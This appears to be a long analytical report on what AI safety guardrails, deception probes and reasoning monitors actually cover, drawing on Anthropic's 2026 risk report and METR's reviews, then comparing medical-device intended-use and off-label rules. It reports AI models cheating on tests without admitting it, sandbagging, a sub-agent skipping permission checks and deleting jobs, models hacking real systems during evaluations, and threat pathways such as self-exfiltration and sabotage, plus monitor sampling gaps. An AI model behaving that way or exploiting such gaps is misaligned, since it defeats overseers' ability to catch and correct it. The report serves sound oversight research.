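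Meta released the classifier Llama Guard 3 in 2024 to screen conversations for harmful content. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) used it to screen the actions of AI agents, such as sending email or moving money. On a hand-built set of actions, it flagged 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable actions. Ray also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack it. It flagged 54% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary tasks.

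The false-block rates are nearly equal, so a change of threshold does not explain the difference. But the samples were small. The hand-built set had 60 actions and AgentDojo supplied 35 injections, so the 95% confidence interval around the 54% runs from roughly 38% to 70%. Ray also gave the classifier only the text of each injected instruction, without the surrounding tool output. An instruction to send a file somewhere can look harmless until you know it came from a stranger's email, so some of the misses may have been unavoidable. Even so, 54% is far above the 10% in the invented example. A tool that catches half the failures of a type it was not built for is useful, provided that nobody assumes it catches 85% of them.

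Newer guardrails show larger gaps. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long logs of agents at work, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether a guardrail can tell if behaviour breaks a written policy supplied with the case. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100, which combines the share of unsafe cases a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

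| Guardrail | Built to screen | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and responses | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | User-written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2, no special training | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

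PolicyGuard scored highest of any tool on its own benchmark and lowest on agent logs. The scores around 60 are harder to interpret because F1 depends on how common unsafe cases are. If half the cases are unsafe, a tool that flags everything scores 67.

GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored at least 66 on all three benchmarks. Specialist models beat it on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, but none performed as consistently. The large untrained models in the lie-detection experiment had a similar advantage. For failures nobody has anticipated, a capable general model with clear instructions may be a better first check than a small specialist, though it costs more to run on every output.

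The guardrails' confidence was unreliable too. Every public guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) above 30 points on at least one benchmark. Many systems automatically accept confident "safe" verdicts and send only doubtful ones to a person, so a confident mistake may never be reviewed.

These benchmarks vary the format of the material more than the kind of harm. The same data leak may appear as a user's request in one test and as a step in an agent's log in another. The results are therefore good evidence of how detectors perform in new settings, but weaker evidence of how they perform on new types of failure.

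### Attempts to widen what a detector covers

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to detect deception, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer of the model and the tokens used. The choice of instructions to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. So they wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They conclude that developers should match probes to the kinds of deception they are worried about instead of looking for a universal detector.

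The best single probe raised the average AUROC across the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the targeted probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the researchers chose after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the probe for that type beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases.

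Knowing the type of deception helps, but less than having examples of it. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the targeted probes closed only about a third of the gap to a near-perfect score. On sandbagging, the best targeted probe reached 0.657. Running several probes together also raises the false alarm rate, since five probes that each flag 1% of honest answers could together flag nearly 5%.

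Training probes on broader data has had mixed results. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo-style probe on the more varied data from the targeted-probe project, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others. Hopkins and colleagues also gained nothing from mixing lie types. *Telling FIBS* reports a better result, but its probe differed in more than its training data, so the improvement may not come from broader training.

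Training on varied formats clearly does help detectors handle changes of format. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each as several kinds of record, including a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They retrained a very small guardrail model, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, on these records, with an added training objective that pulls different versions of the same case together inside the model. The retrained model, UniGuard, scored 66.4 on ATBench, up from 9.8 before retraining, 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, up from 4.3, and 74.9 on DynaBench, up from 56.7, an average gain of 45 points. Its performance on ordinary prompts and responses barely fell. A version trained on the rewritten cases without the special objectives still gained about 32 points, so most of the benefit came from the data. A separate objective that penalises overconfidence brought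 the calibration error below 10 points on all three benchmarks.

Pham and colleagues took a harm that the UniGuard guardrail could already recognise and extended its detection to other formats. They do not claim that it will handle new kinds of harm, which is a harder problem.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a system in which a router reads each conversation and sends it to one or more of five small, specialized guardrails. These cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The researchers trained and tested RouteGuard on 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets, covering 15 categories of harm.

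On familiar data sources, RouteGuard barely beat the best single guardrail at naming the category of harm, with an F1 of 72.2 against 71.8. On two sources held out of training, it scored 53.1 against 46.4. Its score fell less than those of the alternatives, but the change of source still lowered it by about 19 points. At the simpler task of telling safe from unsafe on the held-out sources, RouteGuard and the best single guardrail scored almost the same, at 66.3 and 66.1.

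RouteGuard is easier to extend than a single guardrail. When a new kind of threat appears, developers can train one more specialist, leave the others unchanged and update the router with a fifth of the data. When Mo and colleagues instead retrained single guardrails on one new domain after another, the guardrails became worse at identifying the categories of harm. But someone must first identify the new threat and collect examples, and until then the router has no category for it. Conversations that the router classifies as harmless bypass all five specialists, so if it misclassifies an unfamiliar failure as harmless, RouteGuard reports the conversation as safe without any specialist having examined it.

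## What AI developers say their safety tools cover

A team that installs a guardrail without running its own transfer tests must rely on the developer's account of what the guardrail covers. That account is usually a model card, a short document published alongside the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format and asked developers to name a model's intended uses and users, list out-of-scope uses, and report test results separately for the groups and conditions the model is likely to encounter. The card resembles a medical device's statement of intended use, except that developers normally publish it without a regulator's approval. Large AI developers also publish system cards, which are longer and describe a deployed system together with its safeguards.

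Developers often leave out a model's limitations when they document it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. The study covered models of every kind, and large developers usually write fuller cards for their safety tools.

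### Five safety tools

The table draws on Meta's model cards for Llama Guard 4 and Llama Prompt Guard 2, Google's card for ShieldGemma 2, OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, and Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, all from 2025. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Tool | What it looks for | Material and languages | Limits the developer states | Result when it flags nothing |
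|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 categories of harmful content, from violent crime to misuse of code interpreters | Text in eight languages, and images | Some categories, such as defamation and elections, need up-to-date facts; attackers may manipulate the classifier | "Safe" |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Text that tries to override a model's instructions | Up to 512 tokens at a time; the larger version handles eight languages | Attackers may adapt to it; it does not judge whether the content is harmful | "Benign" |
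| ShieldGemma 2 | Sexually explicit, dangerous or violent images | Images | Results depend heavily on how the policy is worded; test data may not match real use | "No", meaning no breach of the policy in question |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the user's written policy forbids | Text; OpenAI's language tests covered chat, not classification | Classifiers trained on many labelled examples can do better; it is slow and costly to run | No breach of the supplied policy |
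| Constitutional Classifiers | Attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Prompts to Claude and its answers | Some jailbreaks may still succeed; Anthropic advises using other defences too | The user receives the answer |

A careful reader can learn roughly what each tool is for from all five documents. The documents differ more in how they treat a result that finds no problem. Llama Guard returns "safe" when it finds nothing in its 14 categories. The model card lists those categories, but someone reading the output in a log sees only the word. Pham and colleagues also dropped the categories when they converted every verdict to "safe" or "unsafe" to compare guardrails that used different labels. That is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but a company that does the same on a dashboard loses the information about what each tool checked.

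Meta is more explicit about Prompt Guard, stating in its card that the tool checks only whether a text tries to override instructions, not whether the request is harmful. A plain request for help with a poison can therefore be labeled "benign". In the Llama Guard card, Meta also refers readers to Prompt Guard for attempts to override instructions, so a developer who reads both cards can see that neither tool replaces the other.

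ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard judge content against a written policy. This makes a finding of no violation harder to misread, but it also makes the user responsible for the scope. The tool is unlikely to flag a failure that the policy doesn't mention, and the developer can't have tested it on every policy that users might write. OpenAI's language tests measured how well gpt-oss-safeguard converses in other languages, which is only indirect evidence that it can apply a policy in them.

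In an automated test of jailbreak attempts about weapons, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Because the test covered only weapons, the 4.4% figure doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle fraud or a model lying to its users. Attackers had been splitting harmful requests into pieces that looked innocent on their own, so in 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

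The developers' published tests mainly measure how well each tool catches the failures it was designed to catch. Outside researchers have produced most of the catch rates for other failures. The low rates they found don't necessarily contradict the tools' model cards. Llama Guard, for example, failed on long agent logs, which are outside its stated use. Someone building with Llama Guard who read its card closely would know that its developers hadn't promised good results on such logs, but not how bad the results would be.

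### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitors have no model card of their own, because each one combines a monitoring model, its instructions and the model it watches. The nearest thing to a general scope statement is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper with contributors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper recommends monitoring "alongside existing safety methods" and states that monitoring, like every other known way of overseeing AI, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

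Some of that misbehaviour leaves no trace in the text a monitor reads. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and they did not reliably admit to it when asked. In December 2026 the institute also reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a monitor that reads their reasoning can cover less.

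The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to run standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is and, where appropriate, to publish the scores in its model card. This would be a sensible place to state a monitor's scope, because developers need to revalidate the monitor for each new model and users would look in that model's card.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

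Developers also combine the results of many tools to make claims about whole models. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its first part concerns misalignment, meaning roughly that a model's internal processing pursues something a reasonable, fully informed person would object to. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

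The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the argument works. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances. The risk from each part is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

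Anthropic cites different evidence for different factors. To argue that broad, unknown misalignment is very unlikely, it cites its experience with earlier models, its training methods and an alignment assessment, which is a set of tests of how a model behaves. For the third factor, it relies largely on monitoring and measures that block dangerous actions. It also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because in tests they were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps and at disguising their actions. This claim supports many of the others, because a model that could hide its plans might pass the alignment assessment and evade the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its claims would fail if this one were false.

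Anthropic's monitoring covers only part of its internal use. One monitor checks model outputs, including reasoning, in the company's most common agent tools. A second checks both prompts and outputs, but only for a sample: 25% of potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. A second stage then filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

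A clear result from a sample covers only the actions in it, so finding no misconduct in the 0.2% sample is weak evidence that rare misconduct is absent. At that rate, a single harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If the system samples actions independently, a model would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the chance of sampling at least one reached 50%. Other checks may catch the model sooner, and the second monitor also reads anything the first one flags.

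*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an incident that the company's monitoring did not cover. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out about the agents when they noticed the damage. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

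Anthropic discloses many of these limits itself. It says that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also says that the monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that a model could in principle predict. Elsewhere in the report, it claims to protect model weights (the files that make up a model) only against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes nation-states with advanced attacks, an exclusion more concrete than those in most model cards.

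Mowshowitz thinks the weak point is the step from specific threats to overall risk. Anthropic examines eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors, or copying itself out of the company's control, and argues that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that a company's handling of eight dangers it anticipated is little evidence of how it would handle one it did not. The transfer tests had a similar problem, since success on familiar lies was a poor guide to success on held-out ones. Mowshowitz also objects that the analysis concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes, such as a model carelessly launching agents that do damage.

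### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

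An invented example shows why that last doubt matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and an assessment that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. If the assessment would catch 90% of such models, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would catch half, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it would catch one in ten, only to about 9%. The assessment's result is the same in all three cases, so someone who doesn't know its sensitivity can't tell how much reassurance to take from it.

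Limited capabilities also reduce risk, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is not very dangerous even if every detector misses its intentions. This makes limited capability a stronger argument for safety than a passing result on a test of uncertain reliability, but the argument weakens as models improve. It also depends on measuring capabilities correctly, which is harder if a model deliberately underperforms.

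METR describes its review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version contained examples that the public one withholds, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

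The October verdict fits a pattern in which reviewers accept the overall risk rating more readily than the tests offered in support of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, pointing to limited capabilities and to experience with earlier models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

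Anthropic has acted on some of this uncertainty. In the August report, it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after a series of hacking incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Its recorded response to the October review was limited to feedback before publication, after which METR made minor changes to wording and method. METR expects different terms for future work because Anthropic has announced closer access for outside evaluators.

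Anthropic has replied at more length to a different METR report, on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The reply is a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The letter does not address the criticism of the misalignment evidence.

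### Has a laboratory over-read a narrow detector?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI laboratory treating a clear result from one narrow detector as proof that a model was safe overall. Anthropic, whose reasoning is the easiest to inspect, combined many kinds of evidence and published a list of ways it could be wrong. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because outsiders rarely see how staff use a detector's results in internal decisions. Three episodes come close to such a case in different ways.

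In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development in any field was very low. Its models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model lacked the ability. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic reasoned that if Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the risk in any field was very low.

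METR (2026) agreed with the rating but judged the evidence "inadequate to establish this". The survey sample was small and the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

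By the August report, the gap between the rating and the evidence was harder to dismiss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the second episode, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on traffic from the outside contractors who give Anthropic feedback on its models. This involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to the security commentary. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so nothing reached reviewers. The number of flags would have looked the same if there had been no dangerous requests.

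When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts that weren't from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. It still raised its February rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating had assumed that the classifiers covered more than they did, which is a different mistake from expecting a biology classifier to catch other kinds of harm.

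The third episode began with evaluations of hacking ability in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected, and some of them broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR.

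Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is useful but limited evidence that the scan works, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, so finding them doesn't show how well the scan detects incidents that look different.

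## Rules on intended use, and how medical devices are used in practice

Medical device makers have less freedom than AI developers in what they say about a product. They must declare what a device is for before they sell it, and that declaration determines how much evidence they need and what they may claim in advertising. It does much less to limit how doctors use the device afterwards.

### How a declared use sets the evidence

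In the UK, the purpose a maker declares for a product determines whether it is a medical device. If it is, the MHRA explains, that purpose also determines its risk class, from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III, and the class determines the evidence the maker must supply. The TORTUS software, for example, transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes, and its maker has declared it as Class I. If it also began to support diagnosis, it would probably move to a higher class, even if the underlying language model stayed the same.

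US rules similarly tie evidence to a device's declared role. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) catalogues 104 AI products that the FDA had cleared for interpreting medical images by October 2023. Besides triage tools such as the stroke software, it includes detection tools, which mark suspicious spots on the image, and diagnosis tools, which supply a score or category. Some products do both, and a few interpret the image without a doctor.

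Triage tools made up 59% of the catalogue. They show only whether the software has flagged a scan and don't mark the image. The core study the FDA requires for them tests the software without doctors, which helps explain how Viz.ai could do without a reader study. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, so a hospital that wanted AI help diagnosing a bleed would have found none in the catalogue cleared for that purpose, even though these tools searched the same scans for the same bleeds.

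A maker has an incentive to declare a narrow use because it requires less evidence. McNamara and colleagues did not examine makers' motives, so it is unclear whether this explains why triage is so common. A maker can sell a triage tool without testing how carefully doctors read the scans it leaves unflagged.

### Whom the declaration binds

A device's declared intended use restricts its maker more than its users. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, note that device rules around the world require marketing, including websites, brochures and conversations with customers, to match the claims a regulator has approved. US clinicians may depart from the label, so a surgeon can lawfully use a device in a way that its sales representative may not promote.

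Australia makes a similar distinction. *Understanding regulation of off-label use of medical devices*, guidance from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats off-label use as a clinical decision, which therapeutic goods law does not regulate. The clinician must tell the patient that the use is off-label and obtain their informed consent. Companies face criminal and civil penalties for advertising an unapproved purpose, even if only health professionals see the advertisement. They may answer a treating clinician's question about off-label use, but volunteering the same information may count as promotion. A company with useful information about an unapproved use may therefore withhold it until a clinician asks.

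The UK guidance discourages off-label use more strongly. MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* tells users to follow the manufacturer's instructions and warns that anyone who departs from them does so at their own risk. The user or their employer could be liable if the device injures a patient. If no suitable device exists, which the guidance calls rare, the clinician should document a risk assessment and take precautions. They must also tell the patient about the off-label use and record it in the patient's notes.

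Most of the MHRA's examples of harm are physical, such as a catheter meant for a vein that left a piece behind after use in an artery. One example closer to the problem with detectors is a laboratory that runs a diagnostic test on a type of sample the maker has not recommended. The laboratory is responsible for that test and should have strong data to support it. By the same standard, anyone wanting to use a lie-detection probe on an unfamiliar kind of lie would have to run a transfer test first.

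Team-NB's *Data generated from 'Off-Label' Use of a device* (2022) gives the view of the EU's notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before they go on sale. EU device law mentions off-label use without defining it. Makers may not suggest uses beyond a device's intended purpose. Clinicians who use a device outside that purpose are accountable for doing so and may face consequences under national law.

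Once a device is on sale, its maker must also look for systematic off-label use, to check that the declared purpose is still right. For stroke triage software, that would mean looking for hospitals that treat unflagged scans as normal. A maker that finds such a pattern should try to reduce the misuse and consider whether it reflects a real medical need. If it does, the maker may need a formal clinical study before extending the label. Team-NB thinks the existing off-label cases will seldom be enough evidence, because without a study protocol even a large number of them carries about as much weight as individual case reports.

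### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the idea of a declared use to AI systems. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider writes in promotional material as well as in the instructions. A provider would therefore take a risk by advertising a detector as a complete check on AI agents if only the manual said it was limited to prompt injection.

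The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour (*Article 3*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Relying on stroke triage software to rule out a blockage would probably qualify, because the FDA has already warned doctors against it.

The EU AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI used in areas such as hiring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* summary, a provider's instructions must explain the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and limits of performance, among other things. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that deployers should learn about "precluded uses".

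The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (named in the text as "automation bias"), and to override or stop the system. Oversight must address foreseeable misuse as well as proper use.

For remote biometric identification, the rules require more than awareness, because at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This protects against false matches (commission errors) but not against a failure to recognise someone (an omission error), because then there is no match to confirm.

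*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a reviewer with too many outputs to read in a shift may skim the ones the detector has cleared, even if they understand automation bias.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, a deployer who changes what a system is for, and so makes it high-risk, is treated as its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives an example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Device law is less strict for doctors, since a surgeon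 who implants an adult heart valve in a child does not become the valve's manufacturer.

After such a change, the original provider must help the new one. Under the text as amended in 2026, this includes telling it about known limitations and failure modes and giving it access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In the Copilot example, Microsoft's ban could have this effect. The company that ignored the ban would then have no right to learn how the system fails, although it is among those most likely to need that information.

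Companies that build a guardrail model into a high-risk system could face a similar gap. Article 25 requires the system's provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. It exempts components that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A small open-source classifier would probably be exempt.

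Of these four articles, only Article 3 applies now. Its chapter took effect on 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Article 3 contains definitions, which impose no duties by themselves, and the EU has postponed the three articles that do. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an amending law published on 24 July delayed the high-risk rules, including Articles 13, 14 and 25, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices fall in the second group, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

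The delay is partly due to a lack of technical standards, as only one had appeared by October 2026. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also described the EU's AI Office as still drafting guidelines on how responsibility is divided when several companies contribute to a system. If a model of high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its makers can keep selling it without meeting the new rules until they significantly change its design. Some detectors on sale today may therefore stay outside the rules for years.

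Since 2 December 2026, a newer part of the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this rule without intending that use, if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and the provider has not built in adequate technical safeguards. Forbidding the use in the instructions would not meet the safeguard requirement.

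### What makers put in their statements

In 2022, Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked companies for the intended use statements of 203 radiology AI products on sale in the EU. They received 157 and analysed 139 after removing duplicates and discontinued products. Of these, 132 lacked at least one of six items drawn from international standards, and more than half contained three or fewer.

| Item in the statement | All products (139) | Triage products (18) |
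|---|---|---|
| How the product works and how to use its output | 116 (83%) | 18 |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) | 17 |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) | 17 |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) | 17 |
| Patient population | 29 (21%) | 2 |
| Setting in which to use it | 24 (17%) | 3 |

Intended-use statements for triage products nearly always named the condition and the user, but rarely the patients or the setting. A hospital can't tell whether its own patients fall outside a product's scope if the maker hasn't described the intended patients.

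The shortest statements left out even more. One maker described its product as software for "prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities", without naming a body part, disease or user.

Stricter law may have improved the reporting of some details. Of the 32 products certified under the EU's current device regulation, 31% specified the patient population and 72% the user, compared with 18% and 54% of the 107 certified under the older directive. But a smaller share of the newer group specified the medical condition (53% against 67%), and the two groups contained different kinds of product.

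The study may understate how much makers tell their customers. It covered only the statements that companies sent in, and some of the missing details may be elsewhere in the manuals. It also left out 46 products whose makers did not reply. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* had a more favourable result, with 11 of 14 radiology products giving full information about intended use. However, it checked only for the task, the type of image and the output. These overlap with the first item in the table, which most of the products in van Leeuwen's study also supplied. The two studies' results are fairly similar on what the software does, and they differ overall because only van Leeuwen's study expected a full account to cover patients and settings too.

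Of the 139 statements, 56 included disclaimers, and van Leeuwen and colleagues judged that 13 of these contradicted the product's own claims. One chest X-ray tool listed suspected findings and showed where they were, yet its maker wrote that it was not a diagnostic device. Another company claimed that its chest CT tool helped users "confirm the absence or presence of lesions", then added that it did not directly generate any potential findings. The claim encourages doctors to treat a clear result as evidence that the patient has no lesions, but the disclaimer seems to contradict this. Doctors can't follow both, though such wording may help the maker in a dispute.

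A complete label can still be a poor guide to what researchers have tested. US rules don't require device labels to state an age range. Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025), in *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, examined 101 high-risk devices that the FDA had reported to Congress as approved for paediatric use, which for devices means patients under 22. About half had no specific age range in their indications. Studies of 33 devices had included patients under 18, but only 13 of those devices received indications that gave a specific paediatric age range. Three other devices received indications for under-18s although their studies had included only adults. A doctor following one of those three labels could therefore treat a patient younger than anyone in the device's studies.

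Makers' advertising can also differ from what a regulator cleared. Clark and colleagues compared advertising with clearance documents for 119 devices, in a study covered by HealthITAnalytics' *Discrepancies in Marketing, Clearance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices Found*. They judged 15 discrepant, 8 contentious and 96 consistent. The discrepancies mainly concerned devices that companies advertised as using AI or machine learning although the clearance documents did not mention it. A company can exaggerate a device's technology without advertising it for a new disease, so the 15 cases do not show how many makers promoted off-label use.

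### How often doctors go beyond the label

Hospitals keep detailed registries of implants, which makes their off-label use easier to count. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Valve Devices Implanted in a National Cohort* (Wunnava, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traced 10,875 heart valves that US surgeons implanted in patients under 18 between January 2016 and June 2022. The FDA had approved 61.8% of them for adults only and 8.9% for children. Another 9.9% had no FDA approval for any patient. Most of the rest were of uncertain status, came from the patient's own tissue or were made by the surgeon.

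The share of valves approved for children ranged from 20.7% in infants to 2.9% in adolescents. These figures may understate off-label use because the researchers could not check whether surgeons had put each valve in its FDA-approved position.

Off-label use was even more common in a registry of dissolving heart scaffolds, which are small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open and then break down. *Absorb® bioresorbable scaffold in “established” versus “off-label” coronary lesions* (Huseynov, Behnes and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,082 patients at 93 centres in Germany and Austria, of whom 75.2% counted as off-label.

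The 75% figure is high partly because the registry defined off-label use broadly. Its protocol listed 11 criteria, and a patient who met any one of them counted as off-label. Some criteria concerned the artery, such as a blockage at a fork. Others concerned the doctor's technique, such as not widening the scaffold with a balloon after placing it. Doctors skipped this step in about 700 of the 2,317 off-label patients, though many of those patients may have met other criteria too. The 75% therefore includes patients whose doctors chose to treat harder cases as well as patients whose doctors skipped a recommended step.

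Zapotoczny and colleagues also quote an estimate that 60% to 75% of medical devices or drugs are used off-label. The estimate doesn't separate devices from drugs, and it can't substitute for a count of how people use detectors. The two registries can't either, because neither covers software.

### Whether off-label patients did worse

Patients treated off-label often had worse early results, but the comparisons can't show how much of the difference was due to off-label use itself. The table combines the scaffold registry with *Comparative outcomes of on-label and off-label transcatheter aortic valve replacement* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of replacement valves covering 32 studies and 2,682 patients.

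| Outcome | On-label | Off-label | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: definite clot within 30 days | 0.26% | 1.08% | Yes, narrowly |
| Scaffold: failure of the treated artery within 6 months | 2.6% | 4.6% | Yes |
| Scaffold: definite clot within 5 years | 2.7% | 2.7% | No |
| Scaffold: clot, heart attack or death within 5 years | 17.0% | 20.1% | No |
| Valve: death within 30 days | 3% | 7% | Yes |
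| Valve: death within 1 year | 6% | 10% | No |

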